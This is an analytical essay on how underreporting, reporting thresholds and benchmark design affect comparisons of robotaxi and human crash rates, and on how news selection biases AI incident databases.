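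The injury estimate depends heavily on what counts as an injury. Answers to the survey implied that about 6.4 million people had been hurt in a year, while state police data contained 3.0 million. Blincoe and colleagues counted 2.4 million of the 6.4 million as uninjured because they had sought no medical treatment. This left about 950,000 injuries missing from the police data, or 24% of the total. If the untreated people had been counted as injured, the missing share would have been 53%.

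Two-thirds of the 950,000 were people who said the police knew about the crash. Some may have noticed whiplash or bruising only after an officer had recorded a crash without injuries. Others may have reported the crash themselves later, and many states leave such reports out of their injury counts. Respondents could also have mistakenly placed an older crash in the past 12 months, which would inflate the total by an amount nobody can measure.

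The 2023 edition raised the missing share from 24% to 32%. The original calculation had covered only the injuries of the people interviewed, so Blincoe and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.51 to add other people hurt in the same vehicles. That multiplier may be too high. The averages in the telephone survey work out to about 1.6 injured people for each reported injury crash but only about 1.1 for each unreported one. The multiplier seems to come from both kinds of crash together, and if so, the best estimate is probably between 24% and 32%.

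### What this does to a severity share

With the 2023 figures, police files contain about 68% of injury crashes and 40% of damage-only crashes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 crashes in a police file caused an injury. The selection formula, run backwards, divides each group by its reporting probability:

- Injury crashes: 30 ÷ 0.681 = 44
- Damage-only crashes: 70 ÷ 0.403 = 174
- True injury share: 44 ÷ (44 + 174) = 20%

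The file overstates the injury share by about half. The two probabilities affect this estimate only through their ratio, which is about 1.7. The telephone survey's rates, 84.6% and 64.4%, give a ratio of 1.3 and a true share of 25%, which is about five percentage points higher.

These are national averages, and a city's police may record far more or far fewer minor crashes than average, partly because damage thresholds differ between states.

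### Cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists

Police are much more likely to record injuries to some road users than to others. The table shows the share of hospital patients who also appeared in police records, from Soltani and colleagues and from *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City*, which uses 2013 data.

| Injured person | San Francisco | Swedish city |
|---|---|---|
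| Cyclist | 34% | 8% |
| Car or other motor vehicle occupant | 38% | 61% |
| Motorcyclist | 54% | 63% |
| Pedestrian | 61% | 59% |

The Swedish figures for motorcyclists and pedestrians are based on only a few dozen people. Cyclists have the lowest reporting rates in both Sweden and San Francisco, and differences in severity don't explain this in San Francisco. After adjusting for severity there, the odds that a hospital record matched a police record were 63% lower for cyclists and 47% lower for vehicle occupants than for pedestrians.

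This is partly because many cyclists fall with no one else involved. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* argues that police will probably never record such injuries well. These falls are irrelevant to a comparison between automated and human-driven cars, so using the Swedish 8% to scale up the number of cyclists hit by cars would be wrong.

The British Columbia study avoids this problem because it covers only collisions with motor vehicles. Police records there included 25% of seriously injured cyclists, 37% of pedestrians and 12% of drivers. The figure for drivers is less alarming than it looks because most of their injuries counted as serious only under an insurer's classification. Just 10% of these drivers were in the hospital admissions data, and the insurer's rules reclassify as serious some spinal injuries that an adjuster first judged minor.

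The evidence on motorcyclists and pedestrians is mixed. According to a literature review in the National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026), motorcyclists and cyclists have the lowest reporting rates, but in San Francisco the police recorded a larger share of injured motorcyclists than of injured car occupants. In NHTSA's telephone survey, 49% of injured pedestrians said that nobody had reported the crash, while 39% of San Francisco's pedestrian patients had no matching police record. The survey included people who never went to a hospital, and because it covered only 53 pedestrians, the confidence interval for its estimate runs from 30% to 68%.

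Underreporting also varies with income, ethnicity and location. In San Francisco, patients missing from police files were more often Black or Hispanic than people who appeared only in police files. In British Columbia, hospital patients with no police report or insurance claim were more likely to have low incomes or live in remote areas. A single national correction for pedestrians or cyclists will therefore be too small for some neighborhoods and too large for others.

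### The most serious crashes

Reporting improves as injuries get worse. Blincoe and colleagues use a medical scale that ranks people by their worst injury. They estimate that 34% of people with minor injuries are missing from police files, compared with 27% of those with moderate injuries, 6% with serious ones, and none at the next two levels, severe and critical.

That zero is an assumption, because the 2015 edition spread the missing injuries across the scale using the injuries of survey respondents who had not stayed in a hospital. This all but guarantees that none of the missing injuries will be severe. Yet six of the 77 people who told NHTSA about an injury in an unreported crash had spent at least one night in a hospital, and nine said that their worst injury was a broken bone. Six people are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that not every badly hurt person appears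 in a police file.

San Francisco's records also suggest underreporting. Soltani and colleagues looked for 367 patients whose injuries the hospital assessed as critical and found 277 of them, or 75%, in the police data. Some of the other 25% may have been in the police data but not matched, and some may have been hurt in falls that involved no car, so police could miss a much smaller share of critical injuries from car crashes.

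*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes underreporting as "likely a lesser issue" for crashes with a serious injury or a deployed airbag. This is plausible, since such crashes tend to bring an ambulance or a tow truck, but there is no good estimate of how many go unreported when a human is driving. The number is especially uncertain for airbag crashes, because linkage studies would miss those in which nobody needs a hospital. If police files lacked 10% of the crashes in either category, the true human rate for that category would be 11% higher than the recorded one, and if they lacked 25%, it would be a third higher.

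## Comparing crash files with different reporting thresholds

Teoh and colleagues, researchers at IIHS, concluded that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than human drivers. They left out the Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported to the police. With those crashes included, Waymo's crash rate in their data is 83% higher than the human rate. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers in police files from the same cities.

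Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Police files contain few crashes this minor involving only human drivers. To make the comparison fairer, researchers can add an estimate of the crashes that human drivers don't report, compare only severe crashes, exclude robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't normally report, or use insurance claims instead.

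### Adding the crashes that people don't report

The simplest correction is to divide the human crash rate by the probability that a crash is reported to the police. This keeps every crash in both files, but the result for minor crashes depends heavily on which estimate of the probability the analyst uses. With the reporting rates from Blincoe and colleagues, the human rate rises from 4.1 to about 8.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 7.4 is 13% lower. With the rates from NHTSA's telephone survey, the human rate rises to 5.7, and Waymo's is 30% higher.

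A better estimate would not fully solve the problem, because the method assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes that robotaxi companies report, as Teoh and colleagues point out. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Few drivers would remember such a scrape or mention it to a survey interviewer.

The correction works better for injury crashes, because a smaller share of them is missing, and Waymo uses it only for this outcome. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than a human benchmark of 3.77 that assumes police miss 32% of injury crashes. If police missed 24%, Waymo's rate would be 80% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate 74% lower, so most of its advantage would remain. Waymo gives no confidence interval for the correction, which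 combines several sources, and acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities.

### Comparing only severe crashes

Both the federal reports and police files record serious injuries and airbag deployments, and police files probably omit a smaller share of these crashes than of minor ones. Waymo compares these outcomes without correcting for missing crashes, so its real advantage may be larger than its figures show.

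The drawback of comparing only severe crashes is that few remain. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with an injury and 80 with an airbag deployment, but only three with a serious injury. None of the three was in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so comparing serious injuries between those cities would be meaningless.

Analysts also have to define severity the same way in both crash files. To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo requests the police report and includes a crash only if police coded someone's injury as A or K, the codes it also uses for human drivers. If the report hasn't arrived when Waymo publishes its figures, it marks the crash as unknown, so the most recent count may be too low.

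Towing is a less reliable sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, but 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators send a tow truck for a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is a knocked sensor. Of Jang's 2,450 incidents, 43% involved an evident injury, an airbag deployment or a tow of any vehicle. The share falls to 16% if the only tows counted are those of the other vehicle. Under the looser definition, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. None of the driverless backing crashes met the stricter definition, because they had all qualified only through a tow of the automated vehicle.

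### Reading every report

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that took place off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a human was driving, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. This left 736.

Three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They considered the impact, the damage, the likely reason for any tow and the injuries. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the researchers had to agree to settle a case, and all three discussed the rest.

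Of the 736 crashes, 80 were judged reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, which together make 22%. Counting the "maybe" cases is the cautious choice because it makes the robotaxis look worse. The combined share was 83% for head-on crashes and 7% for backing crashes. It was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, which could mean that Cruise had more serious crashes or fewer trivial ones. Only mileage could show which, and only Waymo had usable mileage figures.

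Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those 89 had no human driver. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers over 222 billion miles. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49, partly because about half of the Waymo cars were empty. Nobody died in any of the reported robotaxi crashes.

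The 81% leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, and none of the human crashes with unknown severity did, the difference would be 72%.

#### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
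| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so we can infer almost nothing from it. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage is small for all crashes but large for those with injuries.

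The most likely explanation is that police in San Francisco record few crashes without injuries. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco data but 29% in Phoenix, where the damage threshold for a police report was lower. Waymo (2025) also says that California's police data systematically miss damage-only crashes. The 35% is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars drive worse in San Francisco. The injury figures are also uncertain because they rest on seven Waymo crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

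Changes in the mileage data may also affect the city results. In the federal estimates that IIHS used, human driving rose by 29% in the San Francisco area and fell by 18% in Phoenix in 2024. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how states report mileage, but they found in tests that this didn't alter the overall conclusion.

#### How much depends on the researchers' judgment

The federal reports sometimes mention police involvement, which gives a rough check on the coding. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. The steady increase suggests that the coding reflects real differences between the crashes.

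Teoh and colleagues also take these figures as a sign that they overestimated how many crashes people would report. This is less convincing, because the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. About 92 of the 180 were crashes they had coded as not reportable. But police may come to a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi, so the check doesn't show that the researchers counted too few crashes either.

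The coding would have to be very wrong to reverse the main result. The researchers counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as reportable. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, about 203 would have to be reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139. If they had counted only the 25 they were confident about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. The conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower is much more certain than the exact figure of 68%.

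IIHS considers this method unsustainable because the number of reports is growing too fast for people to read them all. Jang instead gave the narratives to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written rules for deciding whether a crash was reportable. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS study, the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or "maybe", compared with the researchers' 21.6%.

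Jang then edited some narratives to see whether the model's ratings changed when they should. Adding an injury, an airbag deployment or another clear trigger raised the rating in 94% to 100% of cases. But edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name, changed the rating about 18% of the time. The model also rated 18% of airbag crashes as not reportable because the company's narrative never mentioned the airbag, even though another field in the same report recorded it. An analyst should therefore check the coded fields before relying on a model's rating of the narrative.

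### The same crashes with a different injury share

The IIHS data show how much a reporting threshold can change the share of crashes at a given severity. The table compares all 736 crashes with the 159 that the researchers considered possibly reportable.

| Highest injury severity | All crashes | Share | Possibly reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 641 | 87.1% | 104 | 65.4% |
| Minor | 56 | 7.6% | 25 | 15.7% |
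| Moderate | 13 | 1.8% | 10 | 6.3% |
| Serious | 6 | 0.8% | 6 | 3.8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 2.7% | 14 | 8.8% |
| Any injury, including unknown | 95 | 12.9% | 55 | 34.6% |

The share of crashes with an injury rises from 13% to 35%, and the share with a serious injury from 0.8% to 3.8%, only because the threshold removes more of the less severe crashes. The same six serious crashes appear in both columns. The threshold keeps 16% of the crashes without injuries, 58% of those with injuries and all of the serious ones, and these percentages are the reporting probabilities in the selection formula.

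The table counts crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes, though some may not have caused an injury. If none did, the injury share would still rise from 10% to 26%.

The June 2025 amendment to the Standing General Order also raised the share of reported crashes that were severe, though probably by less, because it removed only some of the low-damage crashes.

Recorded crash rates can fall for the same reason. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.6 per million miles. That is a quarter below the 7.4 in the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024. The new rule could account for some or all of the fall, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the software improved. The two studies also select crashes differently, and the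 later mileage is an estimate.

A trend that spans the June 2025 change in reporting rules should include only crashes that companies had to report both before and after it. Airbag deployments per million miles are a good choice. Waymo no longer compares its rate for all crashes, including damage-only ones, with a human benchmark, because no data file on crashes involving human drivers has a reporting threshold that depends on who hit whom.

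Waymo doesn't expect the amendment to affect its injury figures. This is reasonable for injuries that need hospital treatment but less certain for mild ones, which don't make a crash reportable by themselves.

Even after the amendment, the federal file isn't equivalent to police data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies risk penalties if they don't report, so they are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies.

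### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's researchers published their main comparison after the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo still uses this method for the figures on its website, which now cover 271 million miles.

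Waymo's advantage varies by crash type. At the human benchmark rate, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections by June 2026, but they had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. The IIHS study found a similar pattern. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind, which an automated car has less control over, was 40% lower, with a confidence interval that includes no difference.

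A benchmark must also use the same unit as the robotaxi data. Police record a collision between two ordinary cars as one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a robotaxi and an ordinary car involves only one vehicle from the fleet. Waymo therefore compares crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the national rate for human drivers was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the crash rate would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it should.

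Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data wouldn't count the car as a crashed vehicle in either case. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits crashes that a Waymo car may have caused without being hit.

Location affects the benchmark even more. Waymo uses human crashes from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. IIHS uses whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.28. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. The remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from the choice of streets, though the studies also cover different years.

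Waymo's approach is better for comparing its cars with people driving in the same places, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile. But the result depends on a model of how risk varies across a city, and that model does not adjust for time of day. The IIHS benchmark is easier to reproduce, although it averages in many quieter roads that Waymo's cars never used.

### Insurance claims

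Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. If a robotaxi dents someone's car, the owner has the same reason to file a claim as if a person had been driving. Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used liability claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers over 25.3 million miles. In a liability claim, someone seeks payment for harm that the insured vehicle allegedly caused.

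Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, according to Jang's paper on insurance pricing. Its claim rates were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than those of human drivers in the same areas. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with recent car models, which tend to have better safety technology, and its rates were still 86% and 90% lower.

The 92% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo's true average over that distance were seven claims, it would still have two or fewer about 3% of the time. A true reduction of around 70% is therefore just about compatible with the data.

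Liability claims leave out most crashes in which someone else was at fault. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi and injures a passenger, the claim would normally go to that driver's insurer. Jang's federal crash rate for Waymo is about 13 times the claim rate of 0.43 per million miles, although the two cover different periods. Claims are therefore good evidence of the harm Waymo is liable for, but they can't show how many people are hurt in crashes involving its cars. Outside researchers also have less access to claims than to police files.

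Ride-hailing companies are another possible source of data on human drivers, since their drivers do similar work to robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human-driven Uber trips, using reports to California regulators. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, and Cruise had a higher one. Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about a million miles at the time, and Cruise's fewer still, so the comparison is mainly useful as an example of the method. Waymo says no public source yet gives both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

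The studies draw on different crash data, but all of them depend on Waymo for its mileage.

| Comparison | Waymo's crashes | Human crashes | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reports to NHTSA, screened by IIHS | Police files | 68% fewer reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Waymo's reports to NHTSA, with police reports and video for some outcomes | Police files, with a correction for injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious-injury crashes |
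| Di Lillo and colleagues | Liability claims | Liability claims | 88% fewer damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

The agreement between the first two comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share most of their Waymo data. The claims are a more independent check. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, all three comparisons would make its cars look safer than they are, but correcting this would lower the 68% only to 65%. Only a very large error would remove the difference.

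### The RAVE checklist

Two competent teams can get different answers from the same crashes because they have so many choices to make. In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and the automated-vehicle industry met in Washington, DC, to discuss how to make such studies more reliable. Some of them then wrote a list of recommendations, published that August as *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Retrospective studies use crashes that have already happened, rather than simulations or predictions. According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), the checklist is meant to guide researchers and help readers judge the quality of a study.

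One of its main recommendations is to reconcile differences in crash reporting, which all the methods above try to do. It also recommends matching the data on human and automated driving as closely as the available sources allow. A reader can check whether both datasets cover the same places, years and types of road, and use the same definition of a crash.

The checklist also recommends crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one automated system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. The first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer, but in miles per crash both beat their benchmark by 250,000.

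A study can follow the checklist and still be wrong, because careful methods can't supply missing mileage or unreported crashes. The checklist also isn't fully independent of the studies it helps readers judge, because employees of Waymo, Cruise and Swiss Re helped write it, as did two of the three people who wrote the IIHS study. They brought detailed knowledge of the data, but Waymo is assessing its own research against a standard it helped write. Waymo publishes that assessment along with its crash data, so outside researchers can check both.

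## Which incidents reach the news

The public has no equivalent of the federal crash files for deepfakes, hiring software and most other AI systems, so analysts rely on databases compiled from news stories. Whether an incident gets into one depends largely on media selection, meaning which incidents become news. Researchers have measured media selection most carefully for road deaths, because they can use police files to find the deaths that the news left out.

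### From incident to database entry

Before an incident enters a news-based database, someone has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system. Someone then has to disclose it, a news outlet has to cover it, and the database's maintainers have to add it. The reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the incident passed the earlier ones.

Modest differences at each step multiply into a large one. Suppose a serious incident has an 80% chance of passing each of the five steps and a minor one has a 40% chance. The database will contain about 33% of the serious incidents but only about 1% of the minor ones, so a serious incident is 32 times as likely to be included. If news outlets covered both kinds equally but nothing else changed, it would still be 16 times as likely.

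Many harms never reach the news because the people affected don't know about them. Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, a job applicant may never learn that faulty software rejected him. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse harms.

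People who notice a harm may not know that AI was involved, for example if nobody asks whether a crashed car's driver-assistance system was on. Conversely, the AI Incident Database can include cases where the AI later turns out not to be at fault, because it accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is implicated.

Companies rarely volunteer information about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. These filings are for investors, so a company might have disclosed an incident elsewhere. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the developer or operator had responded publicly to only 5.8% of new incidents since the AI Incident Database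 began recording responses in 2023.

The last step is getting a news report into the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit one through a web form, and editors review it. In March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active were current or former editors. If these contributors have less time, the database grows more slowly. It took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

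An incident that makes the news may still be missing from a particular database. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, are compiled by hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories into incidents. Of the 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016, 6,129, or about two-thirds, appeared only in the OECD's monitor. Different definitions of an incident, and failures to match the same incident across databases, may explain part of this gap.

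Counting news reports instead of incidents gives far more weight to the famous cases, because a single incident in the AI Incident Database can have from one to 58 reports. Incidents also differ in scale, and Mengesha and colleagues note that an entry may describe one victim or hundreds.

Databases can also influence the news. Abraham and colleagues describe how a 2026 post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. A rise in coverage after such a story could be due to the publicity rather than an increase in fraud.

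### What makes a crash newsworthy

*Crashing the gates* (De Ceunynck, De Smedt and colleagues, 2015) measured which traffic crashes reached television news in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. A trained coder watched the crash items on the evening news of the two main channels from 2006 to 2012 and looked for each crash in the police file. The channels covered 1,122 of the 183,822 injury crashes in the file, or 0.6%.

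The news channels covered 22.5% of the crashes in which someone died at the scene, but only 0.3% of other injury crashes. Fatal crashes therefore made up 54% of the injury crashes on the news and 1.5% of those in the police file. The fatal share on the news was about 37 times the share in the police file, and the true factor is probably higher because police files omit many slight injuries.

Each additional death also multiplied the odds that a fatal crash made the news by about five, with other factors held constant. Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*, found a similar pattern in Japan. They compared 12,987 fatal crashes in police data from 2016 to 2020 with articles in the country's two best-selling newspapers. The *Yomiuri* reported 45% of the crashes and the *Asahi* 22%. The shares in this table are lower overall because they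 exclude articles that didn't identify the driver at fault or the driver's age.

| Deaths in the crash | Crashes in police data | Covered by the *Yomiuri* | Covered by the *Asahi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12,667 | 34% | 16% |
| Two | 284 | 60% | 39% |
| Three or more | 36 | 81% | 78% |

The *Yomiuri* and the *Asahi* covered nearly the same share of the worst crashes, but the *Yomiuri* covered twice as many of the ordinary ones. The *Asahi*'s more selective coverage therefore gives a more distorted picture of severity. Crashes with several deaths made up 2.5% of fatal crashes in the police data, 4.3% of those in the *Yomiuri* and 6.5% of those in the *Asahi*.

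Coverage also depends on who died, where the crash happened, and which vehicles were involved. In Flanders, the odds of coverage were 3.6 times as high if a child was among the dead, and 37% lower if a person aged 65 or over was. They were 2.4 times as high for fatal crashes on motorways, perhaps because the resulting traffic jams affect many people. The odds were also higher if a bus was involved and lower if a motorcycle was. Motorcycle crashes got little attention in Japan too, where the *Yomiuri* covered 14% of fatal collisions between cars and motorcycles but 34% of those in which a car hit a pedestrian.

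In *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012*, Macmillan, Roberts and colleagues (2016) searched the *Evening Standard*, London's most widely distributed local daily, for coverage of cyclist deaths recorded by police. The newspaper had covered 40% of the deaths among women and 23% among men, and 41% of those in central London compared with 20% in the outer boroughs. These differences were smaller and statistically weak after adjustment for year, age and other factors, but they are still a reason to be cautious about using news stories to work out which groups suffer the most harm.

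News coverage can appear to exceed 100% of fatal crashes when newspapers and police count deaths differently. The *Yomiuri* reported 69 fatal crashes in which a driver under 30 hit no other person or object, but the police data contained only 46. Japan's police data count only deaths within 24 hours of the crash, whereas a newspaper may also report someone who died days later.

All these studies cover mostly or entirely human drivers. Their percentages can't be used as reporting probabilities for AI incidents, because a driverless car is newsworthy in itself. News outlets' tendency to favor severe incidents is more likely to apply to AI incidents than the percentages are.

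### Coverage can change while harm stays the same

The *Evening Standard* covered three of the 51 cyclists killed in London in 1992–1994, or 6%, and 31 of the 40 killed in 2010–2012, or 78%. A count based on its coverage would have shown a tenfold increase in deaths, although the real number fell by about a fifth. The number of cycling trips nearly doubled over the period, so the risk of death per trip fell even more.

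The newspaper never covered more than 14% of motorcyclists' deaths, and the share ended at 5%, so it had not simply become more interested in road deaths. Macmillan and colleagues think cyclists' deaths became more newsworthy as more Londoners cycled and politicians promoted cycling. Campaigns also kept some deaths in the news. Eight cyclists killed between 2004 and 2011 each appeared in 10 to 31 articles, many of which called for safer roads.

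Rarity seems to increase coverage. Bristol had 11 cyclist deaths in about 15 years and Cambridge 13 in 21 years, and their local newspapers covered every one. London had about 15 a year, and until 2003 the *Evening Standard* covered 7% of them. Coverage in London then rose steeply, but the number of deaths there hardly changed, so rarity can't explain the rise.

The same pattern appears in aviation. Van der Meer and colleagues, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026), found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. Kolomiiets warns that databases relying partly on the press will therefore contain too many of the most striking events.

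*Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News* counted 9,443 articles about plane crashes in four national Dutch newspapers from 1991 to 2015. It measured them as a share of all articles published, to allow for changes in the newspapers' size. That share rose over the period, while the number of crashes and deaths fell.

This result measures how much newspapers wrote, not how many crashes they covered. A single disaster can produce hundreds of articles. The downing of flight MH17 in 2014, which killed 298 people, most of them Dutch, probably explains part of the rise. A database that counts incidents would include MH17 once, however many articles there were. The London study is more relevant to such databases because it measured whether each death got any coverage.

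Severity can't explain all of these differences, because deaths from different causes get very different amounts of news coverage. The research publisher Our World in Data compared US news coverage with causes of death and found that terrorism's share of coverage was nearly 4,000 times its share of deaths (summarized in Media Cloud's *Does the News Reflect What we die from?*).

A new AI product is likely to go through a similar change. Its first death may be national news, while its tenth gets a paragraph in a local newspaper or nothing at all. A scandal can also send reporters looking for milder cases that they would previously have ignored. In this invented example, a system causes 10 deaths and 1,000 minor injuries every year, and only the coverage changes:

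| | Actual harm each year | In the news, year 1 | In the news, year 2 | In the news, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Minor injuries | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Deaths as a share of the total | 1% | 47% | 15% | 23% |

News coverage of an AI system could change even if the system stayed equally dangerous. Reporters might cover nearly every death in the first year after its release, look for minor injuries too after a scandal in the second, and lose interest in the third. Judged by the severity of the reported incidents, the system would seem to become much less dangerous and then somewhat more dangerous. None of the traffic studies followed a new technology from its first death onward, so the size of this effect for AI is unknown.

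The subjects reporters cover change over time. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were prominent in the AI Incident Database from 2015 to 2018 but that coverage of them then declined sharply. Attention moved to algorithms with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 to ChatGPT and other generative AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a declining share and others only intermittent attention. A theme's share can fall because another theme has become more popular, even if the harm is as common as before.

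Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, because a constant bias affects both ends of the comparison equally. This holds only if the bias is stable. In London, news coverage of a cyclist's death became 13 times as likely within two decades, with most of the change after 2003. Public interest in AI has changed faster, so it is worth checking that the bias is stable before relying on a trend.

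### Testing the AI Incident Database against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well a news-based AI database tracks incidents. They compared the database with California's mandatory reports and found a correlation of only 0.123. The news-based series contains 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into phases, an idea borrowed from public health. The six phases include "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and two kinds of "endemic" harm. A month's phase depends on how its count compares with the average for that series and on whether the count is rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

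A separate method found three dates when the level of incidents shifted in the news-based series and five in California's. Only two dates matched, February 2021 and November 2024. California's series also shifted in August 2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the suspension of Cruise's operations, but the news-based series did not. The news-based database includes the most important incident of the period, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October, but one more incident barely changes a monthly count.

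These results are good evidence against using monthly counts from the database as a measure of all collisions. They are much weaker evidence about severe harm, because the test didn't compare severity. Most of California's reports could be minor bumps, which newspapers have little reason to cover. A database that included every collision with a serious injury and no minor ones would be useful for estimating severe harm, but it could still fail this test. A better test would compare the database only with California collisions that injured someone.

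The two series also cover different vehicles and places. The news-based series includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas, which a human driver was supposed to be supervising. Abraham and colleagues remove the Teslas only later, when they discuss how experts might interpret the data. Some of the disagreement between the series therefore comes from these differences rather than from media selection.

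Random variation lowers the correlation further. Suppose California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered 8% of them at random. The expected correlation between the monthly counts of all collisions and covered collisions would be about 0.44, so that is a better benchmark than 1 for the observed 0.123. The observed correlation is still lower, so chance selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

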